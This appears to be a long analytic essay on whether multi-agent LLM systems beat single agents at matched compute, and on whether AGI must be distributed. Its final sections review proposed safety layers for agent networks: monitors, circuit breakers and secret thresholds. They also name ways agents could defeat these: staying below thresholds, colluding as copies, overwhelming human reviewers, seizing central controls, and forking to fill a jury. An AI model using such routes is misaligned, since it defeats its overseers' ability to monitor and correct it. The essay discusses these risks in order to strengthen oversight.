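Suppose a model answers hard yes-or-no questions correctly 60 per cent of the time, and its mistakes are random. Five copies of it answer each question separately and then vote. The majority is right if at least three copies are, and the chance of that is

$$10(0.6)^3(0.4)^2 + 5(0.6)^4(0.4) + (0.6)^5 \approx 0.68.$$

The group scores 68 per cent, 8 percentage points more than the single model, but it uses five times as much computing. One model also scores 68 per cent if it answers each question five times and its most common answer is taken. The gain therefore comes from the extra attempts, whether or not we call them agents. A fair test gives the single agent as much computing as the whole group, so that it can think for longer or try again.

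*PACE* (2026) pools 474 comparisons from eight studies in which the single agent could try several times or had a budget like the group's. On average, the groups scored about 4 percentage points lower. The gap was about 1 point in the studies that controlled how much thinking each side did. Against single agents that could try several times, groups scored higher in only 24 per cent of comparisons. On a broad test of academic knowledge, for instance, debating agents beat repeated sampling of a single agent by 1.3 points at roughly the same cost.

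### Reading the file or reading the summary

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, held the budget fixed most carefully. They gave a single agent and five kinds of group the same number of "thinking tokens", the tokens a model uses to reason before it answers. The questions required several facts in a row, such as "What is the capital of the country where the inventor of dynamite was born?" The groups either took the steps in turn and passed messages along, divided up the question, played roles such as sceptic and fact-finder, debated, or let a judge choose among separate answers.

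With 500 thinking tokens, the single agent averaged 39.0 per cent, against 38.0 for debate and 37.6 for the chain of workers. At every budget except the smallest, 100 tokens, the single agent either did best or was statistically level with the best. Debate led at 100 tokens, by 37 per cent to 29, but Tran and Kiela discount that result because 100 tokens are too few for any useful reasoning. They also found that, with Google's Gemini models, a group produced more visible reasoning than a single agent on the same nominal budget, because a single call tended to stop well short of its limit while a group made several calls.

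They also offer a theoretical reason to expect single agents to do well. Let $Y$ be the right answer, $C$ everything the single agent can read, and $M$ a message that some other agent has written after reading $C$. A standard theorem of information theory states that

$$I(Y;C) \geq I(Y;M),$$

where $I$ measures how much one thing reveals about another. Anybody who has the whole file could write the summary for themselves and then do whatever a reader of the summary would have done. So the best possible reader of the file never does worse than the best possible reader of the summary.

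The theorem is about information and doesn't account for the time an agent needs to work things out. The number 8633 contains all the information needed to find its prime factors, but a colleague who tells you they are 89 and 97 still saves you work. Similarly, an agent with limited computing time can get more use from a message than from the full file. The argument also assumes that one agent can read everything and use it well. Tran and Kiela point out that models often overlook things in long texts, and they predict that groups will become competitive when this gets bad enough. A group also has an advantage when its members have together read more than fits in one agent's context, but engineers can make the context larger.

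### Is it better to debate or to vote?

Agents in a group can argue with one another, which might produce better answers than voting. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, tested this with five copies of a small model on seven sets of questions, including arithmetic, medicine and common sense. In some versions of the debate, each agent saw all the others' answers before revising its own. In others, it saw only some of them or relied on a central agent to combine them.

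| Average score | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 72% | 62% |
| Five agents, best form of debate | 74% | 70% |
| Five agents, vote without debate | 77% | 72% |

Most of the improvement people had credited to debate therefore came from having five answers to choose from. Longer debates did not help. When all the Qwen agents could see one another's answers, their average score fell from 74 per cent after two rounds to about 71 per cent after five.

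Choi and colleagues explain this with a model that works much like drawing balls from an urn. Each of five agents might start with an urn containing three balls for the right answer and two for a wrong one. An agent answers by drawing a ball and putting it back, so it is right 60 per cent of the time. After each round, it adds a ball for every answer the five agents gave, including its own. On average, three of the five answers are right, so after the first round the urn holds an average of six balls out of ten for the right answer, and the agent is still right 60 per cent of the time. Accuracy may rise or fall in a particular debate, but the average across debates does not change. In the experiments, the average accuracy of the individual agents also stayed roughly flat from round to round.

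Agents in this model count answers but ignore the reasons for them. If one agent could show the others a step they had missed, right answers should spread more easily than wrong ones. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) describes both the urn argument and a proof by Hu and colleagues that debate can beat a majority vote. The two results are compatible because they make different assumptions about how agents respond to one another.

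Choi and colleagues also measured how much debate could gain if agents never abandoned a correct answer, which they enforced using the answer key. On formal logic questions, this raised the score after five rounds of debate from 50 to 68 per cent, compared with 54 for a simple vote. Real problems don't come with an answer key, but where a proof checker or a test program can confirm an answer, agents can keep the correct ones in the same way. A single agent can also do this by checking its own attempts.

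### Five copies of the same mistake

Voting helped in the first example because the copies made their mistakes independently. A model with a 60 per cent success rate might instead be right 90 per cent of the time on half the questions and only 30 per cent of the time on the other half, where it has picked up some misconception. A vote of five raises its score on the easy half to 99 per cent and lowers it on the hard half to 16 per cent. Overall, the group scores about 58 per cent, slightly worse than a single copy. Adding more copies lowers the score further, because voting makes the group more likely to give whichever answer the model already tends to give.

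Copies of one model have the same weights and therefore the same misconceptions. They differ only in the random sampling of their output and in the text each has received. Researchers often try to add variety by assigning roles. When Choi and colleagues told copies of Qwen to answer medical questions as a doctor, a psychologist, a mathematician or a programmer, a vote among the copies got 82 per cent right, compared with 79 per cent without the roles, and debate reached 84 per cent. Similar roles made no real difference to a vote on school mathematics. An instruction to think like a doctor can only draw out knowledge that the model already has from training.

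Different models can still make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. If each picked at random from three wrong options, they would agree a third of the time. Agreement was substantially higher between models that were individually accurate, and between models from the same developer or with the same underlying design. Some of this is to be expected, because an accurate model may err only by choosing the most plausible wrong answer. Even so, the models one would most want in a group are also the most likely to give the same wrong answer when they err.

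*HCP-MAD* (2026) proposes a method of debate among different models and reports a small gain. The method scored 54.04 per cent on a test of graduate-level science, compared with 52.53 per cent for a simple vote by independent agents. The gain is probably three questions, because these percentages correspond to 107 and 104 correct answers out of 198, the number of questions in the most widely used version of the test.

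Shared habits also make a group worse at searching. Suppose only one of ten plausible methods solves a problem. If ten agents each pick a method at random, the chance that at least one picks the right method is $1 - 0.9^{10}$, or about 65 per cent. If they are copies that all prefer the same method, the chance may be no better than 10 per cent. A coordinator who gives each agent a different method makes success certain. A single agent that tried every method would also succeed, but might take ten times as long. This is a practical form of the problem with Henrich's model, in which a population of perfect copies never improves.

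### Work that divides and work that doesn't

Saving time is a good reason to use a group if the work can be split. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) looked at longer tasks in which agents search the web, run programs and respond to what they find. They tried 260 combinations of model, task and organisation, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They tested single agents and four kinds of group: agents that worked separately and had their results joined, agents that followed a coordinator, agents that discussed the task as equals, and agents that had a coordinator and some discussion.

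| Task | One agent | Best kind of group | Worst kind of group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | 63% | about 55% |
| Searching the web | 32% | 35% | about 21% |
| Office work | 63% | 66% | about 56% |
| Fixing software | 52% | 51% | 44% |
| Command-line tasks | 34% | 35% | 28% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 57% | 35% | 17% |

Financial analysis is easy to divide among agents. One agent read the news about regulation, another went through company filings, a third assessed the effects on operations, and a coordinator combined their findings. A single agent had to go through the sources one at a time and covered less. To make a stone wall in Minecraft, by contrast, an agent only has to look up the recipe, put the stone in the grid and press a button. The groups assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check the inventory, which every agent could already see.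 Only a third agent did necessary work, and the messages between the agents used up the budget.

An AGI would have to do both kinds of work, and these results suggest that it shouldn't always work as a group. A group could hand a whole planning task to one member, but then a single agent would be doing it.

It is unclear how much of the gain in finance came from extra computing. Yubin Kim and colleagues write that they gave every system the same reasoning budget, but they also report that groups used 1.6 to 6.2 times as many tokens as a single agent for the same performance. The newest models they tested date from 2025. The software and command-line tasks came in sets of only 20, so each score there could be off by about 20 points either way.

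Their most reliable finding is that groups help less when a single agent is already good at the task. They estimate that adding agents starts to do harm once a single agent succeeds about 45 per cent of the time. This is a rough guide, since groups that discussed the office work as equals did slightly better than single agents that already got 63 per cent of it right. Still, if the pattern holds, better models will benefit less from working in groups.

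Groups also differ in how they handle mistakes. When agents worked separately, nobody compared their results or took a vote, so one agent's error went into the final answer. A coordinator could catch some of these errors. Yubin Kim and colleagues estimate from the agents' logs that separate agents amplified errors 17.2-fold, and agents with a coordinator 4.4-fold. These figures measure wasted work, and failure rates differed much less. Separate agents failed 63 per cent of all tasks, groups with a coordinator 54 per cent and single agents 53 per cent.

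Mixing stronger and weaker models did not make up for these drawbacks. In a small test on web searches, mixed teams with a coordinator scored 12.6 points lower on average than teams using only the strong model. Mixed teams whose members worked as equals gained 2 points, mostly because of their stronger members.

Larger groups spend more of their effort on coordination. Three agents form 3 pairs that may need to talk, while ten agents form 45. Yubin Kim and colleagues extrapolate that ten agents would take about 157 turns on a task that one agent finishes in about seven. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026), a study of agents that build applications together, found that each agent used the fewest tokens in teams of about eight. Token use doesn't measure how good the applications were.

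### A debate inside one model

If single agents do so well, it may be because each is internally a group. Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026) argue something close to this in *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*. (This is Junsol Kim, not the Yubin Kim who led the study of agent teams.) Two of those colleagues, James Evans and Blaise Agüera y Arcas, also co-wrote the historical argument that every intelligence explosion has been social.

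They studied reasoning models, which are LLMs trained by reinforcement learning to write out their thinking before they answer. They gave 8,262 problems to two of these, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, and to ordinary models from the same families. Another LLM counted four kinds of conversational behaviour in the written reasoning: asking a question and answering it, shifting to a different perspective, setting perspectives against each other, and reconciling them. After allowing for length, DeepSeek-R1's reasoning was 35 percentage points more likely than its ordinary counterpart's to contain a question with an answer, and 21 points more likely to contain a shift of perspective. For QwQ-32B, the differences were 46 and 38 points.

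To find out whether this style helps, Junsol Kim and colleagues intervened inside a smaller model that had learned from DeepSeek-R1's output. They used a tool that breaks a network's internal activity down into thousands of features, each of which tends to respond to one recognisable thing. They chose a feature that is active when someone in a conversation expresses surprise, as in "Oh!", and turned it up while the model played an arithmetic game. The model had to combine given numbers to reach a target, for example making 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4:

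$$(30 - 25 + 3) \times 4 = 32.$$

Turning up one conversational feature in the model raised its accuracy over 1,024 puzzles from 27.1 to 54.8 per cent, while turning the feature down reduced accuracy to 23.8 per cent. Randomly chosen conversational features also helped more than other random features, but only by about 4 percentage points.

In another experiment, they trained a small model on the same game and rewarded it only for correct answers in the right format. Its accuracy rose from almost nothing to about 58 per cent, and it began to question and disagree with itself more often, although it wasn't rewarded for this. They then repeated the training with models that had first learned from examples of either dialogue or monologue about the same problems. After 40 steps, the models that had seen dialogue reached 38 per cent accuracy, and those that had seen monologue reached 28 per cent.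 With a second small model, the figures after 150 steps were 40 per cent for dialogue and 18 per cent for monologue.

These experiments are good evidence that the conversational style contributes to the model's reasoning, but they don't show that several perspectives are at work. When the researchers turned up the surprise feature, the model compared its results with the target far more often and more readily abandoned an approach that wasn't working. One person surprised by a result might check it in the same way, without a second perspective. The sample monologue in the paper goes straight to its answer without expressing any doubt. The dialogues may therefore have helped by giving the model examples of self-doubt, and a hesitant monologue might have worked just as well.

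The judge's count of the voices is also inconclusive. It counted five in the reasoning about one chemistry problem, including a sceptical one that kept re-examining assumptions. Junsol Kim and colleagues tested this judge on transcripts of human debates with the names removed, and it assigned 82 per cent of the words correctly when there were two speakers. The test shows that the judge can tell real speakers apart, but because every debate had at least two, it doesn't show that the judge would count only one when a single person argues with himself.

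The paper leaves open whether such reasoning is a discussion within a simulated group or one mind simulating a discussion. The collective claim depends on whether the voices could pursue goals separately. They hardly can, since they share one set of weights, process the same text and are trained as a unit to get the same answer right. (How to count agents in software is a further question.) The finding better fits Vygotsky's view that reflection is an argument someone has learned to have alone. The models had already learned from a great many human arguments before this training began, so the habit may come from us.

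### Learning from the last generation

A group can also consist of learners who come one after another. In *Artificial Generational Intelligence*, Cook, Lu and colleagues (2024) compared a series of short-lived learners with one that lived as long as all of them together. The agents used reinforcement learning on three small tasks: memorising a string of digits, visiting coloured goals in the right order on a 7×7 grid while seeing only the nine squares ahead, and finding a short route between cities whose positions might be hidden.

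In the main version, each new generation began with random weights and could watch the best agent from the previous generation. The older agent was always visible at first, then appeared less and less often until the new agent had to act alone. The new agent was rewarded only for its own performance, so it was free to copy or not. On the digits, the first generation with a predecessor to watch already did better than a lone learner that had trained for as long as five generations. Successive generations also outperformed the lone learner on the grid. On the routes, they did better than it after two generations but then improved little.

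Cook and colleagues attribute the result to "primacy bias", the tendency of such learners to be shaped too strongly by their earliest experience. A lone learner soon settles into a mediocre routine that it has trouble leaving. A newcomer can see what its predecessor achieved without inheriting the weights that produce that routine. To test this explanation, they reset the last two layers of a lone learner's network, so that it partly started afresh. The resets improved its performance even without a predecessor, and combining resets with predecessors worked better than either alone. This suggests that the benefit of generations comes partly from forgetting, which a single system can do, and partly from observing a predecessor.

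The older agent in these experiments can't see the newcomer and learns nothing from it, so this is a very limited kind of society. The researchers also picked the best member of each generation for the next one to watch, and some of the advantage over a lone learner may come from this selection. The comparison counts only the experience in one line of descent.

In a related experiment, Cook and colleagues trained some agents alongside an expert that could see everything and made deliberate mistakes. When the expert made too few mistakes, the agents came to rely on it and explored less, and their later generations improved less.

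In Tessler and colleagues' study, chains of people playing video games usually had no such advantage over solo players. People may get stuck in their early habits less than these small networks do. If so, a more flexible learner would gain less from being replaced.

Later simulations such as *TerraLingua*, whose LLM agents die and leave texts behind, have much richer worlds. It is harder there to compare a group fairly with a single long-lived agent, because one agent's context may be too small to hold several lifetimes of experience. The long-lived agent would then have to leave notes for itself, much as the mortal agents leave them for one another.

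## Is distribution a constraint on AGI or a way of describing it?

Experiments that compare groups with single agents bear on the collective claim, but they can't settle the constitution claim, that intelligence is a property of agents together with their surroundings and never of an agent alone. A single agent that outperforms a group still needs a computer, electricity and a question that somebody else wrote, and anyone who holds the constitution claim can attribute part of the agent's success to these. The claim might therefore be true without limiting what anyone can build.

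### A battery, a wire and a socket

Barack and Jaegle (2022), in *Extended Intelligence*, defend the claim with an argument about dispositions, which are tendencies to respond in particular ways under particular conditions. Fragility, for example, is a glass's disposition to break when something hits it. They define intelligence as the disposition to perform tasks successfully. A student who is good at mathematics could solve problems she has never seen, so her intelligence includes what she would do as well as what she has done.

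To show how to identify what has a disposition, they use a circuit with three parts: a battery, a copper wire and a bulb socket. A bulb screwed into the socket lights, but none of the six combinations of just one or two parts can light it. The battery alone has nowhere to hold a bulb, the socket alone has no current, and the two together still need a wire to connect them. So only the whole circuit has the disposition to light bulbs.

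Barack and Jaegle then turn this into a general test. The philosopher C. B. Martin imagined a wire with a "fink", a device that makes the wire go dead whenever it touches a charged battery. The wire can conduct electricity but never does. Barack and Jaegle argue that a fink must be an addition to the thing it disables, because a thing that fails just by being what it is never had the disposition. So if an agent fails at a task with nothing added to it, either nothing has the disposition to do the task or something larger than the agent has it.

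Barack and Jaegle apply the test to three men with Alzheimer's disease, adapting the story of Otto and his notebook. In their version, Otto has no notebook and must find the Metropolitan Museum in Manhattan. He turns at random, stays out of the traffic and the river, and eventually gets there because the streets form a grid. Notto has a notebook and gets there much faster. Wotto has lost his phone in the woods and can't find his way back to his car. They conclude that Otto-in-Manhattan navigates, rather than Otto, and that intelligence in general belongs to an "agent-in-context".

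The difference between Otto and Wotto depends partly on how much time they are allowed. Someone who wanders at random in a wood of limited size will almost certainly find his car if he lives long enough. Barack and Jaegle accept that there has to be some threshold for doing a task at all, and with a longer time limit Wotto would count as a navigator too.

They also conclude that AGI "in the strict sense is impossible". By strict AGI they mean an ability to perform tasks in general, whatever the task and context, so the conclusion limits what engineers can build less than it seems to. They say that the idea makes sense once someone qualifies the kind of generality, and that work on agents with many skills is not fruitless. If a machine outdid the cleverest human at everything people do today, they would reply that the technology behind it would also have changed what people can do, so comparing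 it with today's people would be unfair. That may be true, but the machine would still have done all the tasks, which is all that the usual definition of AGI requires.

### Does fragility belong to the glass or to the glass and the hammer?

An agent might be intelligent because of how its brain or program works, and need the right surroundings only to show it. Fragility is similar. A glass needs a blow to break, but we attribute fragility to the glass alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that a glass vase seems to be fragile because of its irregular atomic structure, which it has whether or not a hammer is nearby.

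Barack and Jaegle already treat one item in their circuit this way. No light appears without a bulb, yet they count the bulb among the conditions and not among the parts. One could do the same with the wire and the socket, and say that the battery is disposed to light a bulb whenever somebody connects it to them. If $A$ stands for the agent, $E$ for its surroundings, $C$ for being given a task and $R$ for success, the choice is between

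$$\big[(A \text{ and } E) \text{ and } C\big] \Rightarrow R \qquad\text{and}\qquad \big[A \text{ and } (E \text{ and } C)\big] \Rightarrow R.$$

These are logically equivalent. Moving the bracket changes who gets the credit, but not when success occurs.

Notto and his notebook could also share the credit. In *Finkish Dispositions*, the philosopher David Lewis describes paired dispositions, where two things are each disposed to respond to the other and jointly produce the result. Notto would then have a disposition to find his way with a good notebook, and the notebook would have a disposition to guide a reader.

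Barack and Jaegle raise a version of the objection themselves and call it profound. A plant needs carbon dioxide to make oxygen, but the carbon dioxide in the air is not part of the plant. They answer with what they call the specificity condition, which says that anything an agent needs for every type of task is only a background requirement. Otto needs oxygen to navigate, but he also needs it to play tennis and do sums, so oxygen is not part of the system that navigates. His notebook helps with some tasks and not others, so it can be part of that system.

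This condition seems to include and exclude the wrong things. A plant needs carbon dioxide to make oxygen but not to turn towards the light, so the condition would count carbon dioxide as part of the system that makes oxygen, which is the result criticized as absurd in the objection. People use language, like oxygen, for nearly everything they do, so the condition excludes it from the system, although Barack and Jaegle list language among the cultural surroundings they want to include. They claim only that their conditions handle a range of central cases, not that they are necessary or sufficient.

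A thing can also have a disposition of its own that depends on its surroundings. If a locksmith changes the lock on a door, the old key loses its power to open that door, though the key itself hasn't changed. Park reports that Lewis and two others hold that all dispositions are intrinsic, meaning that they depend only on the thing itself, while Jennifer McKitrick argues that some are not. On McKitrick's view, the power to open the door belongs to the key, not to the key and the lock together.

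*Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* takes a similar view of minds. It defines intelligence as a capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments, so how intelligent a system is always depends on which goals and environments we have in mind. But the capacity still belongs to the system. A language model on a server in the desert without a power supply will fail at everything, and the paper compares blaming the model for this to a dolphin blaming people for swimming poorly. This view accepts nearly everything that supporters of the constitution claim want to say about context, but it doesn't make context part of what is intelligent.

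Barack and Jaegle insist that their thesis is about the world, not about how to use a word. But they say in a footnote that they would be content if someone identified agents with what they call agents-in-context, which would make it true by definition that intelligence belongs to agents.

### Being connected and being a part

The philosophers Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa have long pressed the general objection, mainly against Andy Clark's idea of the extended mind. *Defending the Bounds of Cognition* begins with a joke: Why did the pencil think that 2 + 2 = 4? Because it was coupled to the mathematician. The mistake, which they call the coupling-constitution fallacy, is to infer that something is part of a cognitive system because it is coupled to one. Nerve cells make a muscle contract, but they are not part of the muscle. Similarly, Otto may rely completely on his notebook, but that doesn't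 make it part of his memory.

Adams and Aizawa think that whether something is part of a mind depends on what goes on inside it. They say thinking must involve states that have their meaning without anyone having agreed on it, whereas the words in a notebook mean what they do only by convention. They also point out that brains handle information differently from the devices people use. Some of this evidence is now out of date, since they include personal computers and mobile phones among the things that can't process language or recognise faces in varied conditions. But their position was always that minds happen not to extend beyond the brain, and in *The bounds of cognition* (2001) they accept that minds could do so.

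Clark's reply, *Coupling, Constitution and the Cognitive Kind*, answers the joke with another, about a nerve cell that thought there was a spiral because it was coupled to the monkey. A single cell in the visual part of a monkey's brain doesn't think, but it is part of what does the monkey's thinking. So a pencil or notebook's inability to think doesn't show that it can't be part of a system that thinks. Clark adds that he never claimed just any connection is enough. The notebook has to be at hand when Otto needs it, easy to use, and trusted without much checking.

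He also imagines Martians born with the ability to store exact pictures of pages they have seen and read them later. He argues that we would surely call this memory, although what the Martians store is ordinary writing, whose meaning depends on convention. If so, only a prejudice in favor of what is inside the skin and skull prevents us from calling Otto's notebook memory too.

Clark is right that the parts of a thinking system need not think. But Adams and Aizawa are also right that showing something is necessary for a task doesn't show that it is part of whatever does the task, and Barack and Jaegle's argument is weakest where it makes this inference. Both sides would expect Notto to reach the museum with his notebook and get lost without it, so their dispute, at least in this case, gives an engineer no reason to expect one result rather than another.

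### One computer, a thousand agents

The collective claim seems more likely to limit what engineers can build, but it faces an objection that goes back to Turing's discovery that one machine can imitate any other. Take any society of agents whose behaviour a computer program could reproduce. At each moment $t$, agent number $i$ has a state $s_i(t)$, which is everything it currently remembers, and receives some messages and observations $m_i(t)$. Its program $f_i$ then gives its next state:

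$$s_i(t+1) = f_i\big(s_i(t),\, m_i(t)\big).$$

The program also determines what the agent says and does. A single computer can work out the first agent's next step, store it, and go on to the second agent. It holds all messages until it has worked out every agent's step, then delivers them and starts the next round. The agents end up in the same states as if they had all run at once on separate machines. If some agents make random choices, the computer can make those choices for them.

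A single computer with enough time and memory can compute anything that a society of computable agents can, because it can run the agents in turn. With 1,000 agents, this takes about 1,000 times as long on a computer of the same speed, plus some time for switching between them, so an hour of the society's work would take nearly six weeks. The computer also needs enough memory to hold all the agents.

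Slowness matters a great deal when conditions change quickly. The crew on a ship's bridge has three minutes to fix the ship's position, and a computer that took six weeks would produce a position that was long out of date. A lone computer also can't see what is happening in a thousand different places, but one agent with many cameras could. The argument also leaves open how anyone would find the right programs. Perhaps the only practical way to develop a general intelligence is to let many agents compete and learn from each other for years. Whether a system is distributed can therefore limit its speed, its access to the world and how easily it can be built, but not what it could compute.

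A supporter of the collective claim can reasonably answer that the society is then inside the machine. The claim says that AGI must consist of many interacting agents, which could all run on one machine. A simulation of 1,000 agents still contains 1,000 agents. Evans and colleagues could even welcome the argument, because they imagine an agent that meets a hard problem by creating a society of perspectives inside itself. A perspective that gets stuck creates a smaller society of its own, and each society dissolves once it has solved its problem.

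This answer makes the claim defensible but changes its meaning. The claim is now about how to organise a program and no longer requires building many machines, and a program can be divided into parts in more than one way. Two agents with 10 possible states each are equivalent to one agent with 100 possible states, one for each combination. In general, $N$ agents with $k$ states each are equivalent to one agent with $k^N$ states. The single agent does exactly what the group does, so an outside observer can't tell from its behaviour which description is correct.

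### How many agents is that?

People are easy to count because each has one body, one brain and one continuous life. Software has nothing that plays all these roles at once. Suppose a model runs as a coding assistant. A user asks it to fix a program, and it starts four subagents to look at different files. One crashes, and the assistant starts a replacement. It then combines their findings into one answer.

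| What one counts | Number |
|---|---|
| Sets of weights | 1 |
| Contexts open at the busiest moment | 5 |
| Contexts opened altogether | 6 |
| Users whose request the system is carrying out | 1 |

The useful way to count agents depends on the question, and none of these counts is the single correct one. Someone looking for shared misconceptions should count sets of weights, and someone working out how much the system can read at once should count contexts.

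Forking makes it harder to say whether a system is one agent or many. If somebody copies an agent halfway through a job, the two resulting agents share a past and behave identically until they receive different input or make different random choices. It would be odd to say that the copying alone had turned an isolated agent into a society. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) raises the same difficulty for monitoring large networks, since operators can delete and restart an agent, and agents can create proxies and subagents.

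Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks the number of agents hardly matters. Chollet had complained that people who expect an intelligence explosion think only of individual agents, and in MIRI's reply Yudkowsky says he doesn't see what the word "individual" adds. He argues that "the pragmatic consequences are the same" whether we imagine a hundred agents or a single agency, if the whole behaves from outside as though it were coherently pursuing a goal.

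The condition about coherence matters because a hundred agents that work against each other won't behave like one. Even a hundred coherent agents may behave differently from a single agent when someone interferes with them. If an operator shuts one down, the other 99 may carry on, and an auditor may be able to read the messages that pass between them. So the number of agents can matter a good deal to anyone who wants to stop or inspect a system, though not to someone who wants to know what it can do when left alone.

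### A test for constraints

A claim about AGI is a constraint if it implies that some system will fail at some task when given a stated budget of computing power, time, data and contact with the outside world. People who reject the claim must be free to predict otherwise, or the result of testing the system can't favour either side. A claim that leads to no such prediction is a description. Either kind of claim can be true or false.

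The budget and the tasks need stating because generality depends on both. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) argues for this formally, and treats generality as a relation between an agent, a range of tasks with weights, and a budget. A simple score shows the effect of the weights. If task $t$ has weight $\mu_t$, and an agent with budget $B$ succeeds at it with probability $p_t(B)$, its overall score is

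$$G = \sum_t \mu_t\, p_t(B).$$

A machine that succeeds at 90 per cent of legal problems and 10 per cent of plumbing problems scores 74 per cent if law has a weight of 0.8 and plumbing 0.2. With the weights reversed, it scores 26 per cent. *The Relativity of AGI* concludes that forecasts of when AGI will arrive are category errors unless they specify details such as these weights. That criticism is fair for vague forecasts, but a forecaster can easily avoid it by naming a test and a budget in advance.

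| Claim | A prediction that would make it a constraint |
|---|---|
| Inheritance | No system that learns without human texts, records or demonstrations will handle the full range of human tasks with the computing power available to today's developers. |
| Participation | A system that learns from an archive and then works in isolation will fail at tasks that a similar system manages after living among people, even if both have the same information. |
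| Collective | A single agent will fail at tasks that a group manages with the same total computing power and the same tools. |
| Constitution | None that its opponents would deny. |

The inheritance claim passes the test easily. It is probably false if resources are unlimited, as the example of evolution suggests, but it may well be true if they are realistically limited. In that case, it limits what a developer can do in practice, though not what is possible in principle. A developer who started from nothing would need other resources to replace what human writing supplies.

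The participation claim is also testable if its supporters name tasks that, unlike making a promise, don't involve other people by definition. Judging new physics papers is one such task. The claim would gain support if a model that had talked with physicists stayed better at it than one that had only read transcripts of those conversations.

The collective claim constrains AGI only if it specifies what counts as one agent. A reasonable rule might be one set of weights, one context and no subagents. Under that rule, the claim predicts that single agents will fail, and the comparisons made so far mostly contradict it, though they cover only narrow tasks. Without a rule, defenders of the claim can attribute any single agent's success to a society inside it, and explain any group's failure by saying the group wasn't a real society.

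The constitution claim implies that no agent will do equally well in all surroundings, but people who think that intelligence belongs to agents alone accept this too. Yudkowsky says that he knows of no major technical writer in the field who thinks problem-solving can happen independently of the environment. He adds that people still function on the Moon, where an octopus would not, because the Moon has enough in common with the Earth for learning from experience to work there. A supporter of the constitution claim can reply that astronauts need spacesuits and many engineers, but the two sides again agree about what happened.

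The two sides could usefully measure how well an agent performs when its surroundings change. Barack and Jaegle compare Fred, a master maker of stone axes, with George, who pushes a few buttons in an automated factory in the year 3000 and makes far better tools. They say that neither is simply more intelligent, and they warn against assuming that Fred would outdo George if both had grown up in George's world. That caution is sensible when only one change of world is considered. But if the two had the same upbringing in each of ten very different worlds and Fred did better every time, the difference would have to come largely from Fred. An engineer would want to know about that difference, and could measure it without deciding whether the intelligence belonged to Fred or to Fred-in-context.

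### Where forecasters should look

A description can still change where people look. Someone who thinks of AGI as a single machine will test each new model alone and wait for one to pass. Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind think these tests could miss AGI's arrival. Their "patchwork AGI" hypothesis is that general intelligence may first appear in a network of agents that each lack it. Their reasons are mostly economic. The most capable model is too expensive for most jobs, so businesses use cheaper specialised agents and pay for software that sends each task to a suitable one. Common standards for communication between agents make this easier. AGI would then be a "state of affairs", something like a mature economy.

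Tomašev and colleagues suggest looking for networks that routinely solve problems no member can solve alone, over a broad enough range of subjects. Forecasters could track the hardest tasks that any coalition of agents manages. They could also study which agents communicate with each other, in case a stable and closely connected "intelligence core" forms. A network might become an AGI gradually, or suddenly when somebody introduces a better way of assigning tasks. If the network included people, but the agents set the goals and hired them only for narrow jobs, Tomašev and colleagues would still call it an AGI in a weaker sense.

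One objection is that when "no member can solve it alone", the reason may be the members' equipment more than their intelligence. In the financial report example, the work needs several agents because each has different tools, such as a search engine or the ability to run code. If the agents are all copies of one model, giving one copy all the tools might be enough, and a forecaster who had tested the model with a full set of tools would have predicted the ability. Groups also tend to help less as single agents improve, so the period in which only a network is general could be short or never come. Testing networks would still be worthwhile, because the effort is small compared with the harm of being taken by surprise.

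### What safety work examines

Most methods for making AI safe deal with one model at a time. Tomašev and colleagues want to add rules for how agents interact. They propose four layers of defence: the design of the market in which agents trade services, minimum standards for each agent, continuous monitoring, and outside regulation. The market would be a sandbox, with people monitoring and controlling its connections to the outside world. Each agent would have an unforgeable identity tied to a legal owner, and would put down a deposit before risky work and lose it for misconduct. Automatic circuit breakers would slow or halt trading if activity rose suspiciously fast. Monitors would keep some of their warning thresholds secret, since agents might otherwise stay just below them.

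They see a possible advantage in having many agents. The inner workings of a single powerful model are hard to observe, but regulators can watch agents interact, restrict which of them may communicate, and charge for harmful behaviour.

Tomašev and colleagues state openly that the layers must fail for largely unrelated reasons, and this condition is the weak point. If each of the four layers misses one dangerous event in ten and the misses are independent, all four miss only one event in 10,000 ($0.1^4$). If the same weakness defeats all of them, they miss one in ten, and the extra layers add nothing. Agents that are copies of one model are likely to share their weaknesses, and so is an AI overseer built on the same model. Tomašev and colleagues mention copies as an advantage for coordination because copies are less likely to have conflicting aims, but this can also make it easier for them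 to collude.

They also acknowledge other problems. Agents are useful only if they can affect the real world, and every channel they use to do so is a possible leak. Agents could send human checkers more decisions than the checkers can review. Whoever runs the central controls could abuse them, or a network of agents might seize them. These rules add to the existing work on single models but can't replace it, because every agent must still be safe by itself.

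Evans and colleagues rely more on institutions. They compare the usual method of training models with human feedback to a parent correcting a child, and argue that it can't scale to billions of agents. Instead they propose "institutional alignment", which would rely on lasting roles and rules, as human societies do. A courtroom works because "judge", "attorney" and "jury" are well-defined roles, whoever fills them. Governments would also have AI systems that check other AI systems. A labour department's system might examine a company's hiring program for bias, and a court's system might review the executive branch's risk assessments.

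Training scales better than the comparison with parents suggests, because developers who correct one set of weights correct every copy that uses it, whereas a parent has to raise each child. But training may not cover how copies behave once they begin to interact with each other or with agents from other developers, and rules for those interactions could help.

A more serious difficulty is that how well a court works depends on who fills its roles. It needs judges who are mostly honest and lawyers who want to beat each other. If copies of one model play the judge, both attorneys and the jury, a mistake they all share may pass through the whole trial without anybody objecting. Courts that use AI agents would therefore need separately trained agents, and perhaps some people, in the roles that are supposed to check one another.

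Institutions also have to count their members. A rule that gives each voter one vote, or requires twelve jurors, assumes that one person cannot become several. An agent that can fork could fill the jury by itself. The identity system that Tomašev and colleagues propose would partly solve this, because it ties every agent to a legal owner, so a court or an election could count owners instead of agents. But agents that share an owner would then have no independent voice, even if they had come to disagree.
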